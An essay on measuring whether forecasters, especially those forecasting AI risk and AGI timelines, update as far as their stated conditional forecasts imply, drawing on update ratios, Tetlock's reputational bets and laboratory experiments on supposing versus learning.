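# Do stated cruxes predict how forecasters change their minds once the crux questions resolve?

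## What a stated crux implies, and how to measure whether a forecaster followed it

A crux is a question whose answer a person says would change their view on a larger matter in dispute. People who forecast the long-run future of artificial intelligence often use the word because they disagree greatly about events that may be decades away, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work) or an AI-caused catastrophe before 2100. A crux gives them some of the evidence sooner. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might name a question that will be answered by 2030 and say what their 25% would become if the answer were yes.

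Once a crux question resolves, meaning its written criteria settle the answer, the forecaster gives a new long-run forecast. Anyone can then compare it with the forecast they gave in advance for that answer. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute lists it as future work in its summary of *Conditional Trees*, to start when its questions begin to resolve in 2030.

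### Conditional forecasts, implied updates and the update ratio

The long-run forecast is the one that the crux ought to move, for instance the year of AGI or the chance of catastrophe by 2100. A conditional forecast is the long-run forecast that a person gives on the supposition that the crux resolves a certain way, so each yes-or-no crux comes with two of them. The implied update is the conditional forecast for the outcome that occurred, minus the forecast that the person held before. The update ratio compares what happened with what the person implied:

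update ratio = (new forecast − old forecast) / (conditional forecast − old forecast)

A ratio of 1 means the forecaster moved exactly as stated, and a ratio of 0 means they did not move. A negative ratio means they moved in the opposite direction, and a ratio above 1 means they moved further than stated.

The two conditional forecasts are not free choices. Either the crux happens or it does not, so the chance of catastrophe is the sum of the chances along the two paths:

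old forecast = P(crux) × forecast if yes + P(no crux) × forecast if no

The old forecast must equal the average of the two conditionals, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is. So nobody can coherently expect news to push their forecast in one particular direction on average, and anyone who does expect this should change their forecast now. A sceptical participant in one forecasting project discovered this rule by accident. The participant guessed that there was about a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upward, then realised that the present forecast was probably too low and multiplied it by ten.

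That participant appears in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which describes a 2023 project in which worried and sceptical forecasters looked for cruxes together. The paper also describes an illustrative forecaster who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction, or a collapse with no recovery) at 25%. This forecaster thinks a certain crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their 25% drops to 6.2%, and if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. These numbers satisfy the rule, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 1.24 + 23.76 = 25.

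The example gives the stated conditionals but no outcome. Suppose the crux does happen and the forecaster, asked again, says 20%. They have moved in the right direction and can fairly claim that the event changed their mind, but they had said they would move to 6.2%. The implied update was a fall of 18.8 percentage points and the actual fall was 5, so the update ratio is 5/18.8, or about 27%.

### The scale has to come first

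Many statisticians would measure a change of mind in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), rather than in percentage points, because on the log-odds scale evidence of a given strength moves everyone by the same amount wherever they start. The 27% figure does not hold when changes are measured in log-odds.

| | Forecast | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crux resolves | 25% | | |
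| Stated in advance for "yes" | 6.2% | −18.8 | −1.62 |
| Reported after "yes" | 20% | −5.0 | −0.29 |
| Update ratio | | 27% | 18% |

The last stretch, from 20% down to 6.2%, counts for more in log-odds than in percentage points, because the forecaster's odds must still fall by a factor of about four.

The choice of scale also affects forecasters differently. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts at 1%, gives the crux a 20% chance, and would go to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it did not. Suppose the crux happens and the sceptic reports 2%. The sceptic has then covered 42% of the distance in percentage points and 57% in log-odds. Switching from percentage points to log-odds therefore raises the sceptic's ratio, whereas it lowers the worried forecaster's. An analyst who picks the scale after seeing the answers can widen or narrow the gap between the camps, so it is better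 to write the scale down beforehand.

Forecasts of dates have the same problem, because a change can validly be measured in years or on a logarithmic scale of the remaining wait. Suppose that in 2026 somebody expects AGI in 2050, says that a certain result would bring the date to 2035, and says 2045 once the result arrives. They moved 5 of the 15 years, or a third of the way. On a logarithmic scale of the wait from 2026, they moved about 24% of the way.

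A low ratio matters more than it may seem to, because researchers choose cruxes based on the stated conditionals. They score each question by its value of information, which measures how far they expect the answer to move a person's long-run forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the size of the update under each outcome (measured by the gain in predictive accuracy that the person would expect from it) by the chance of that outcome. For the 25% forecaster, the crux scores about 5% of the value of learning outright whether the catastrophe happens, which matches the best crux of the typical worried participant. But if the forecaster would in fact stop at 20%, and the "no" figure adjusts to match, the same formula gives about 0.3%. A crux that people follow only a quarter of the way therefore has roughly a seventeenth of the value implied by their stated conditionals.

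In the 2023 project, the researchers asked participants for their forecast if the crux happened, then used the averaging rule to calculate the forecast if it didn't. Participants never stated a figure like the 29.7% themselves. When a crux doesn't happen, a study built on such data compares the new forecast with this calculated figure, which is affected by any carelessness in the three numbers participants gave. Sometimes those three numbers are inconsistent and no valid fourth exists. If a person forecasts 25% overall, gives the crux a 50% chance and forecasts 60% if it happens, that case alone contributes 30 percentage points to the overall forecast, so the forecast if the crux doesn't happen would have to be negative.

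An update ratio has to be calculated from one person's old forecast, conditional forecasts and new forecast, rather than from group medians. On one of the project's questions, about evidence of misalignment (AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended), the worried group's median forecast was 20% if the crux happened and 12% if it did not. The group's overall median was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. One person could not coherently hold all these forecasts, because a weighted average of 20 and 12 cannot be 25, and can be 20 only if the crux is certain. The figures conflict because each median belongs to a different participant.

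### Why a forecaster who reasons well can still miss the stated figure

A conditional forecast gives the probability a forecaster would assign if they learned only how the crux resolved. By the time it resolves, they have learned much else, and good reasoning requires them to use all of it, a principle philosophers call total evidence. The stated 6.2% was conditional on the crux alone, so it did not predict what they would think after several years of other news as well.

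Moving from 6.2% to 20% raises the odds of catastrophe from about 0.066 to 1 to 0.25 to 1. To justify that, the forecaster must have seen other evidence that is nearly four times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, assuming this evidence bears on the forecast separately from the crux. That is a lot of bad news, though a few years of AI development could supply it. If a forecaster accepts that the crux happened but attributes the higher forecast to other news, we can examine what that news was and whether it was strong enough.

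The second honest reason is that many different events can meet a question's written criteria, and a forecaster's reaction may depend on which one happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. People who think AI is dangerous may imagine a system that holds out against powerful governments, while people who think it is safe may imagine an incident that only technically meets the criteria. Their stated conditionals then seem to show a disagreement about what the answer would mean, even though both groups might react identically to the same event.

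Suppose the illustrative forecaster's crux can come true thoroughly or on a technicality. They give these a 70% and a 30% share of the "yes" cases, and would go to 2% after a thorough yes and 16% after a technical one. Their forecast for a plain "yes" is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 16 = 6.2%, as stated. If the crux comes true on a technicality, they should say 16%, an update ratio of 48%. If it comes true thoroughly, they should say 2%, a ratio of 122%. Both updates are correct, and the two ratios average to 1 when weighted by their chances. Forecasters who reason well should therefore have individual ratios scattered on both sides of 1, with no systematic lean either way.

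The lean is hard to measure with few events, even with many forecasters, because they all see the same news. If a startling model comes out the year after they state their conditional forecasts, it may push all of them away from those forecasts in the same direction. Two hundred forecasters in that year would then provide little more than one observation.

The conditional question is also ambiguous. A person could read it as asking how the event would change the risk, everything else being equal, or what they would believe about the world on learning that the event had occurred. The two readings can give answers with opposite signs. For example, strict AI regulation in the United States might lower the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force legislators to act. Based on participants' written reasons, Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most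 answered the second question. The averaging rule and the update ratio make sense only for answers to that question. A forecaster who answered the first question but is scored on the second can look irrational even if their reasoning was sound.

### Noisy conditionals make honest people look stubborn

With many forecasters and many cruxes, it is better to fit a line than to average the ratios, because a ratio explodes when the implied update is close to zero and does not exist when it is zero. (For the median participant on each side of the 2023 project, several questions implied no movement whatever.) The analyst plots one dot per person per crux, with the implied update on the horizontal axis and the actual change on the vertical one, and fits

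actual change = a + b × implied update

The slope b takes over the job of the update ratio. If everyone moves as stated, b should be 1.

People do not state their conditionals precisely, so the update their conditionals imply can differ from the one they make, even when they follow their real view. Most of the conditionals in the 2023 project were "flash forecasts", with a recommended ten minutes for each. The Forecasting Research Institute lists very quick forecasts, low probabilities and long horizons among the limitations of *Conditional Trees*. Suppose a forecaster really believes the crux would lower their forecast by 10 points. In a hurry, they write a figure that implies 15, and on another day they might have written one that implies 5. When the crux happens, they move by 10, as they believed they should.

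This error spreads the dots sideways without moving them up or down, and so the best-fitting line becomes flatter. Statisticians know the effect as attenuation, and its size follows from a short formula. Let V be the variance of the real implied updates across people and N the variance of the noise in stating them. Then for perfectly honest forecasters

b = V / (V + N)

If the noise has the same variance as the real updates, b is 0.5. An analyst would then report that people move half as far as they say they will, even though everyone moved exactly as far as they believed they would.

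Noise in the old forecast pulls the slope back up toward 1, because that forecast is used to calculate both the implied update and the actual change, so an error in it shifts both by the same amount. If the noise in the old forecasts, the noise in the conditionals, and the real updates all have the same variance, the slope for forecasters who follow their cruxes is two thirds. So a study could find a slope near 1 because people follow their cruxes, or because the two sources of noise happen to offset a real shortfall.

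Asking each person for the same conditional twice, some weeks apart, would largely correct the flattening of the fitted slope. The correlation between the two answers estimates V/(V+N), and the correction divides the slope by that correlation. This treats every change between the two answers as noise, including changes that come from further thought. But asking twice takes very little effort, and without the correction a slope of 0.5 has no clear meaning.

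### "By 2030" resolves yes early and no late

Most cruxes ask whether something will happen by a deadline. Such a question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline passes. The rare exception is when the event becomes impossible sooner. If a study checks in 2027 on questions due in 2030, almost every crux that has resolved will have resolved yes.

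Suppose there are many copies of the 25% forecaster, each with a separate crux of the same kind. One in five will see the crux happen and should fall to 6.2%. The other four should rise to 29.7%, so the group's average should stay at 25%. But before the deadline, the only questions that have resolved are those where the crux happened. An analyst who looks only at these will see only falls, and might conclude that events are making forecasters less worried.

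The other four also move before the deadline, because each month without the event makes the crux a little less likely. If a question runs for seven years with a 20% chance overall, spread evenly, then after five years without the event the chance that it still happens is about 6%, and the forecaster should already have raised their forecast from 25% to 28.2%. The resolution to "no" adds the last 1.5 points. Anyone who compares forecasts just before and just after the deadline will find almost no movement and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster is stubborn.

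Using an outdated baseline causes a related error. If the crux happens soon after that fifth year, the forecaster should drop from 28.2% to 6.2%, which is 22 points. A forecaster who does so will seem to have overreacted, because 22 points is 117% of the 18.8 points that the original numbers implied. The cleanest practice is to collect the forecast and the conditionals again at regular intervals and to use the latest set from before the event.

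An early yes may carry more information than a late one. A forecast conditional on a yes "by 2030" averages over every date in the window. If the crux is an AI capability that arrives in the first year, the forecaster has also learned that it came quickly, so moving beyond the stated figure could be right.

### Without a comparison group, drift looks like updating

The hypothetical report of 20% in the worked example matches the median forecast of the worried participants in the 2023 project after eight weeks. Their median had started at 25%, and it fell even though no crux had resolved. Six of the eleven people in the group lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had reacted to AI more seriously than they expected in the months after GPT-4's release.

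If one of the cruxes had come true in those eight weeks, an analyst with only before-and-after numbers would have seen a fall from 25% to 20% and attributed all 5 points to the crux, even though the whole change would have been drift.

A comparison group is the usual way to separate a crux's effect from everything else that happened. Suppose Ada and Ben both start at 25%. Ada says the crux would take her to 6.2%, and Ben says it would leave him at 25%. If the crux happens and both then report 20%, Ben's fall estimates the effect of everything else in that period, and the estimated effect of Ada's crux is zero. If Ada reports 10% and Ben 20%, Ada has fallen 10 points more than Ben, so the crux has moved her 10/18.8, or 53%, of the distance she stated. The fitted line makes the same correction for a larger group. The constant a captures the drift that everybody shares, and the slope b measures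 only how much more people moved when they had said they would move more.

Ben is an imperfect stand-in for Ada because someone who thinks a crux is irrelevant probably also reads the rest of the news differently. If worried people both name larger implied updates and drift further for unrelated reasons, the slope will still include some of that drift. Comparing Ada with herself helps. If she has stated conditionals for ten cruxes and two have resolved, we can compare her movement around those two resolutions with her movement in periods when nothing resolved.

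### Reinterpretation, moving goalposts and cruxes that bore no load

If a careful study deals with all this and still finds a slope well below 1, there are three main explanations to test. The first is reinterpretation, where the forecaster agrees that the crux happened but now thinks it matters less than they said beforehand. The second is moving goalposts, where the forecaster replaces a threshold, once it is met, with a harder one, so that the long-run forecast depends on a new question. The third is that the long-run forecast never really depended on the crux, and the forecaster offered it as a reason because somebody asked for one.

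These explanations predict somewhat different data. If the forecast never depended on the crux, it should stay the same whichever way the crux resolves. Reinterpretation driven by attachment to a view should appear mostly when the outcome is unwelcome. Someone who moves the goalposts introduces a threshold they had not mentioned before. Reinterpretation is the hardest to identify because, from the outside, it looks exactly like honestly learning from how the crux happened. A researcher can separate the two only by asking in advance for forecasts under different versions of "yes", as with the 2% and 16% above, and then holding the person to their forecast for the version that occurred.

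### What can be tested without any conditionals

Most forecasters have never stated a conditional forecast, but many have recorded dated probabilities. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test that needs only those probabilities.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability over time. Uncertainty is p(1−p), where p is that probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a person updates by Bayes' rule, their expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty. A person who changes their mind a lot should therefore, on average, become more certain.

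When a belief moves from p to q in one step, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p−1)(p−q). A Bayesian's expected next belief equals the present one, by the same reasoning as the averaging rule for cruxes. The expected value of p−q is therefore zero, so expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25% before the first toss, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then moves to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. The 25% forecaster also passes, because movement falls short of uncertainty reduction by 0.094 if the crux happens and exceeds it by 0.0235 if it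 does not, and these differences cancel when weighted by 20% and 80%.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. Among people who forecast more than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half, so it was something of a personal trait. Careless reporting inflates the statistic, but they calculate that errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, for beliefs near 50%, to produce the whole effect, which they find implausible. The organisers paid people for taking part and encouraged them to revise, which may have caused some of the excess movement.

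Forecasters in that tournament moved too much, while the worry about cruxes is that people move too little. The same person could do both. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster like that would update too much on weekly headlines and too little when a major crux came true. The study didn't examine stated conditional forecasts, so it gives a reason to expect low update ratios on strong cruxes but doesn't measure them.

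A forecaster's sequence of forecasts cannot replace their stated conditionals, because a test that uses only the forecasts is weak exactly where cruxes matter. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single sequence of beliefs can count as irrational for moving too little. In their example, a politician loses the election if he makes a gaffe, and he makes none. An observer's confidence in him should rise by a tiny amount each day, and total movement can be as close to zero as one likes. The same holds for a "by 2030" crux that never happens. They also point out that a person who ignores a piece of evidence altogether still passes the test, since their beliefs match those of a good reasoner who never saw it. A forecaster who ignores a crux would therefore pass too, and only the conditional they stated beforehand can show that they once thought the evidence important.

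The test is almost useless for forecasts of dates. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so we can judge whether a given movement is large or small. An expected year has no such bounds, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for some perfectly rational person. The test therefore can't fault someone who moves their expected year of AGI from 2050 to 2035 and back, unless they also reported how uncertain they were about the year each time.

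## Political experts re-interviewed after events: Tetlock's study

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts comes close to a full test of whether stated cruxes predict how people change their minds. In the 1980s Tetlock, a psychologist, began asking people who comment or advise on politics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 of these experts. For the chapter "Honoring Reputational Bets", he asked experts beforehand how strongly an outcome would count for or against their view of a region's politics. After the event, he asked how much they still believed that view.

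Unlike forecasters answering questions about AI cruxes, Tetlock's experts were revising their confidence in a theory, such as the view that the Soviet Communist Party could reform itself. No event settles a theory in the way that the year 2100 will settle a forecast about 2100. The experts also never said "if this happens, I will go down to 50%". Tetlock calculated that figure from other probabilities they gave him, so some may not have realised how large a change their answers implied.

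### How an expert placed a reputational bet

In 1988, for example, Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. Someone who thought the Communist Party could reform the country and stay in control would expect a different answer from someone who thought the system too brittle for reform. Tetlock's procedure for a dispute like this had four steps.

1. The expert says how likely their own view is to be right, compared with the most influential rival view.
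2. Supposing that their own view is right, the expert says how likely each possible outcome is.
3. The expert does the same supposing that the rival view is right.
4. When the outcome is known, Tetlock asks the first question again.

The bet lies in the gap between steps 2 and 3. An expert who thinks an outcome equally likely under both views has staked nothing on it. If the two likelihoods differ, Bayes' rule says how far the expert's confidence should move:

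new odds on own view = old odds × P(outcome if own view is right) / P(outcome if rival view is right)

A hypothetical expert is 75% confident in their own view and gives the other 25% to a rival view. On a question with two possible outcomes, the expert gives the first an 80% chance if their own view is right and a 40% chance if the rival view is. The second outcome therefore has a 20% chance under the expert's view and a 60% chance under the rival's. If the second outcome happens, the 3 to 1 odds in favor of the expert's view shrink by a factor of three, and their confidence should fall to 50%. If the first happens, the odds double to 6 to 1, and their confidence should rise to about 86%. By giving these estimates, the expert has committed, perhaps without noticing, to dropping 25 points if the second outcome happens and rising about 11 if the first does.

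The calculation allows for only two views. An expert who loses faith in their own view might move to a third, and the comparison with one rival would then miss part of what they had learned. A crux avoids this problem because the forecaster gives a probability for the event itself, whichever theory is behind it.

Experts often miscalculated their forecasts before the events happened. CXO Advisory, an investment-research firm with chapter-by-chapter notes on the book, reports that they gave odds on outcomes as if their own view were certainly right. By the invented expert's own numbers, the first outcome has a 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70% chance. An expert who forecasts 80% has left the rival view out of the calculation, despite giving it a 25% chance of being right. Some of the failure to update may have begun with these forecasts, because someone who was truly certain of their view would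 be correct not to change it whatever happened.

### Foxes honoured more of the bet than hedgehogs

Tetlock found that the experts' style of thinking predicted their performance better than their politics or credentials did. He called the two styles hedgehog and fox, names he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and extend it to everything, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and put together explanations from conflicting sources. Most people fall somewhere between the two, and Tetlock placed them with a questionnaire. The economist John Kay gives some of the items. People lean towards the hedgehogs if they find it annoying to listen to someone who can't make up their mind, or if they think the most common mistake in decision-making is to drop good ideas too quickly. They lean towards the foxes if they can usually see how both sides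 in a conflict could be right.

In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock call "hedgehog" their shorthand for the style that went with the worst predictions in Tetlock's tournaments. Because the label came partly from the results, it shouldn't serve as an independent explanation of why somebody forecasts badly, though it is fair to ask whether the same people also update badly.

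Jason Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on the book, that among experts who had lost their bets, foxes made about 59% of the change that Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs 19%. Some of these experts moved the wrong way, becoming more confident in a view after an outcome that should have hurt it. Experts whose view had done well readily became more confident.

For the invented expert who starts at 75% and loses, the shares work out as follows.

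| | Confidence after losing | Fall in points | Times likelier the outcome was under the rival view, judging by the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Bayes' rule prescribes | 50% | 25 | 3.0 |
| Moving 59% of the way (foxes) | 60% | 15 | 2.0 |
| Moving 19% of the way (hedgehogs) | 70% | 5 | 1.3 |

The last column is the useful one because it restates a small update as a claim about how strong the evidence was. The hedgehog said beforehand that the rival view made this outcome three times as likely as their own view did, but then updated as though it had been only 1.3 times as likely. To defend 70%, they need to explain why the outcome was so much weaker evidence than they had expected. The choice of scale hardly matters in this example, since the shares in log-odds are 62% and 22%.

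Experts who move fully after wins but only partly after losses also break the averaging rule. The invented expert expects to win 70% of the time. A hedgehog in that position who rises by the full 10.7 points after a win but falls by only 4.75 after a loss gains about 6 points of confidence per event on average, whether or not their view has any merit. A fox who falls by 14.75 points after a loss gains about 3, when both should gain nothing on average. After a handful of such events, the hedgehog's confidence reflects very little of the evidence.

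The two percentages do not show that foxes moved further, because each is a share of the change that the person's own stated likelihoods called for. Suppose a fox at 75% gave likelihoods that were closer together, so that the outcome was only about 1.5 times as likely under the rival view. Bayes' rule would then call for a fall of 8 points, and 59% of that is just under 5, the same fall as the hedgehog's. This matters when choosing cruxes for AI forecasters, because the people whose stated conditionals look most informative may be the ones who will follow them least. Researchers who rank questions by the size of the stated update would put the hedgehogs' cruxes first.

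Before the book, in a 1998 paper on what he called belief-system defences, Tetlock measured people's need for closure, meaning a dislike of open questions and a wish for simple, settled explanations. He expected people with a strong need for closure to make confident conditional forecasts and to defend those forecasts after they failed. On that account, the same trait leads people to state large updates and then make small ones.

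### The seven defences

Experts whose forecasts proved wrong gave reasons for not changing their minds. Tetlock sorted these reasons into seven kinds, all of them forms of reinterpretation.

The first defence is that the conditions of the forecast were never met. An economist who said that rapid privatisation would revive Russia could argue, after the slump of the 1990s, that the government had never really carried out the policy, so the slump did not test the forecast.

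The second defence is that an outside shock upset the forecast. President Suharto of Indonesia resigned in 1998. An expert who had expected him to stay in power could say that the forecast was sound until the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which a specialist in Indonesian politics could not be expected to foresee.

The third is the near miss, in which the predicted event almost happened. Some experts who had expected Soviet communism to survive said the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved it. Anyone who had forecast that Quebec would leave Canada had an even better case, because the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point.

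The fourth defence is to claim that the forecast was wrong only about timing. An expert who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada can say that it still will, but later than predicted. This defence is easy to maintain because a forecast without a deadline can't be proved wrong.

The fifth defence is that politics is hopelessly unpredictable, so a single outcome is little evidence for or against anyone's theory. In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a Bet On It blog post about one of Tetlock's papers, Bryan Caplan asks why, in that case, these experts had given such high probabilities.

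Sixth, some experts said that they had made the right mistake. A hawk who had overrated Soviet power might say that overrating an enemy is less dangerous than underrating it.

The last defence is that an unlikely event happened. Someone who gave an outcome a 20% chance expected such outcomes to occur one time in five, and this may have been one of those times.

An expert could sincerely use several of these defences for the same lost bet. Tetlock also found that experts tended to recall giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. An expert who said 20% but remembers saying 40% doesn't need a defence because, as far as they know, the outcome didn't surprise them much. When a crux resolves, the forecaster should therefore see their own written conditional forecast again before giving the new forecast.

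### When a defence is legitimate

Tetlock does not consider the defences irrational in themselves. He draws on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists are right to protect the core of a good theory for a while by adjusting the assumptions around it, because a theory dropped at its first failure would never get far enough to be useful. Lakatos considered these adjustments respectable if they lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and a sign of decay if they only explain away the last failure. Tetlock objects that people use the defences when their predictions fail but not when they succeed.

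Bayes' rule lets us be more exact, because each defence amounts to a claim about the likelihoods. Two of the seven give experts no reason to keep their confidence. The defence that an unlikely thing happened is true, but the fall to 50% already accounts for the 20% likelihood. The defence that the expert made the right mistake concerns the consequences of errors. It may excuse the expert's advice, but it has no bearing on whether their view of the Soviet Union was correct, so their confidence in that view should fall as far as it would have without this defence.

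The near miss can be a good argument. Suppose the invented expert thought Quebec would leave, and split the losing outcome into a narrow defeat and a clear one. Their own view gives separation an 80% chance, a narrow defeat 12% and a clear defeat 8%. The rival view gives these 40%, 15% and 45%. After a narrow defeat, the expert's 3 to 1 odds on their own view shrink only to 12/15 of their size, which leaves them 71% confident in it. That is almost exactly where the average hedgehog would have stopped. After a clear defeat, they should be 35% confident. Weighted by their chances, the two cases average to 50%, which is how confident the expert should be after learning only that separation lost.

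One hedgehog who stayed at 70% proves nothing, and Tetlock's percentages can't show which individual experts had a good excuse. But a whole group of experts whose forecasts failed could justifiably stay near 70% only if most of them had been narrowly wrong, and in that case other experts should have been narrowly right. The 1995 vote should have alarmed experts who had forecast that Canada would hold together, and the coup that nearly saved Soviet communism should have unsettled those who had forecast its end. In Tetlock's data, experts who had been wrong often said they were almost right, but experts who had been right very rarely conceded that they were almost wrong.

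I would not need a theory of irrationality to explain any one of these conversations, but the asymmetry is difficult to explain without one.

The outside-shock defence needs more care, because an expert who says 80% has already left 20% for everything that might go wrong, including financial crises. The defence works only if the shock made the outcome about equally likely under both views. If Suharto's regime would have fallen in such a crisis on anybody's account of Indonesia, its fall is little evidence of who understood the country better. But if the dispute was over whether the regime was strong or brittle, the two views imply different outcomes in a crisis, and the expert who thought it strong has lost the argument.

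Experts who say they were wrong only about timing should lose more confidence in their view the longer the event fails to happen. Suppose that the invented expert's 80% and 40% were the chances, under the expert's own view and the rival view, that a regime would fall within five years. If it does not fall, the expert's confidence in their own view drops to 50%, and they may reasonably still expect the fall. If the regime survives another five years, and each view implies the same yearly chance as before, survival over all ten years is nine times as likely under the rival view, and the expert's confidence should be 25%. The same applies to an AI forecaster who says that a missed milestone is merely late.

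The test of an expert's claim that the conditions were never met is whether the expert would have accepted them as met had things gone well. If Russia had boomed, would the economist have said that the privatisation was too half-hearted to deserve any credit? Clear wording settles much of this in advance. In the exchange at Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock want pundits to make claims that pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could say whether the claim came true without asking what it meant.

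An expert can legitimately appeal to unpredictability if they do so consistently. The appeal implies that the likelihoods under the two views were close together all along, so the expert should withdraw any extreme likelihoods they gave and stop giving them in later forecasts. They should also give up credit for earlier successes.

In a later chapter, "The Hedgehogs Strike Back", Tetlock rescored the forecasts to address the hedgehogs' objections, for example by giving partial credit for near misses. Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes still scored better than hedgehogs after these adjustments. This result makes it less likely that the hedgehogs were good forecasters with bad luck, but it concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that each refusal to update was unjustified.

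### Noise, and claims that were too strong to begin with

The likelihoods were rough. Collins suspects that many were given off the top of the head, with nothing serious at stake and no public embarrassment for getting them wrong. Such errors make people who updated as they said they would look stubborn, through the flattening effect described in the previous section. If Tetlock's shares were slopes of a fitted line, random error alone could produce the foxes' 59% if its variance were about 0.7 times that of the real differences between people. To produce the hedgehogs' 19%, its variance would have to be more than four times that of the real differences, and the likelihoods would then be almost worthless as statements of what hedgehogs thought.

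Dividing the average movement by the average prescribed movement is safer, because errors in both directions then mostly cancel, though not completely. An expert who carelessly understates how likely the eventual outcome would be if their own view were right is more likely to count as a loser and also gets a larger prescribed fall. A group of losers will therefore include too many people whose prescribed falls are too large. Careless answers likewise create winners whose prescribed rises are too large. Noise would therefore make both winners and losers appear to move less than they should. It is a poor explanation of experts who raise their confidence after winning but don't lower it after losing, and it can't easily explain a group that moves the wrong way.

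Systematic exaggeration is a more likely explanation than random error. According to Bet On It, experts in Tetlock's data who said they were at least 80% sure were right only 45% of the time. People this overconfident have probably overstated how strongly their own view predicts events. Suppose the invented expert's view gave the outcome that went against them a 40% chance, not the 20% they stated, and the rival view's 60% was accurate. That outcome was then only 1.5 times as likely under the rival view, so the expert should end up 67% confident in their own view. An expert who says 67% has moved only a third as far as they said they would, but they have reasoned correctly about the evidence and their mistake was the original 20% estimate.

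This reading makes the hedgehogs' 19% look less bad, but it still leaves them at fault for stating likelihoods that were too extreme. Unlike the stubborn reading, it also predicts that experts who learn their likelihoods were too extreme should give milder ones next time. If they keep giving 80% and 20% after every wrong forecast, they have not learned it. The distinction matters for AI forecasters because the remedies differ. If people overstate their conditionals, researchers can shrink the stated updates before choosing cruxes. If people state them correctly and then refuse to update that much, shrinking the numbers only hides the refusal.

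A single round of bets can't separate the two, which may be why Tetlock later turned to repeated ones. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock and colleagues, proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets on the issues that divide them and keep "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage each other to honour the bets. Negotiation helps because a rival has good reason to ask, before the event, whether a narrow loss will count as a loss. An expert who has answered in writing can then use the near-miss defence only as far as that answer allows.

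## Supposing an event versus learning it: laboratory experiments and language models

Tetlock's experts had reputations to protect, so it is hard to tell whether they resisted the evidence or had misjudged beforehand how much it would change their minds. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using questions about playing cards, bags of coloured balls and an old election, where participants have no reputation at stake. Researchers can check whether people who imagine an outcome arrive at the same probability as people who learn that it happened.

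People who suppose an event often change their beliefs by a different amount than people who learn that it happened. When the difference has a clear direction, the people who only suppose the event move less. If the same holds for forecasters, they should update more than their stated conditionals imply, giving update ratios above 1, but Tetlock's experts had ratios well below 1. The experiments ask one group the conditional question and give the news to another, so they never follow one person from a stated conditional to a later forecast.

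### Cards and swing states

By Bayes' rule, if you learn that B is true and nothing else relevant, your probability for A should equal the probability you gave A beforehand when supposing B. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested this in three experiments on Princeton undergraduates.

The first two experiments each had 40 students and used decks of 20 cards. Every card showed a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The experimenter flashed the cards for about half a second each, too fast for the student to count them, and the student then shuffled the deck and drew one card face down. Half of the students were learners. The experimenter uncovered half of their card, showing them for instance that it was green, and asked how likely the other half was to be a dog. The rest were supposers, who saw neither half of their card and gave the probability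 of a dog supposing that the card was green. Each supposer answered the same questions as one of the learners.

One deck held nine green dogs, two green ducks, one yellow dog and eight yellow ducks. Before the student sees any part of the card, the chance that it shows a dog is 50%. If the card is green, the chance is 9/11, or 82%.

In both experiments, learners were more accurate than supposers in 16 of the 20 pairs. The table gives the average errors and how far the answers were from 50%. The "correct" column comes from counting the cards in each deck.

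| | Correct distance from 50% | Learners' distance | Supposers' distance | Learners' error | Supposers' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 13 points | 14 | 19 | 9 | 16 |
| Experiment 2 | 30 points | 23 | 18 | 13 | 21 |

In Zhao and colleagues' card experiments, supposing an event moved people's answers by about the same amount whether the evidence was weak or strong. This differs slightly from their own summary that supposing an event has less impact than learning it. The decks in the second experiment were much more informative than those in the first, and the learners' answers became more extreme to match, but the supposers' answers stayed about 18 or 19 points from 50% in both. The supposers seem to have used the same rough idea of how far evidence ought to move them each time. A forecaster who did this with cruxes would overstate the effect of weak ones and understate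 the effect of strong ones.

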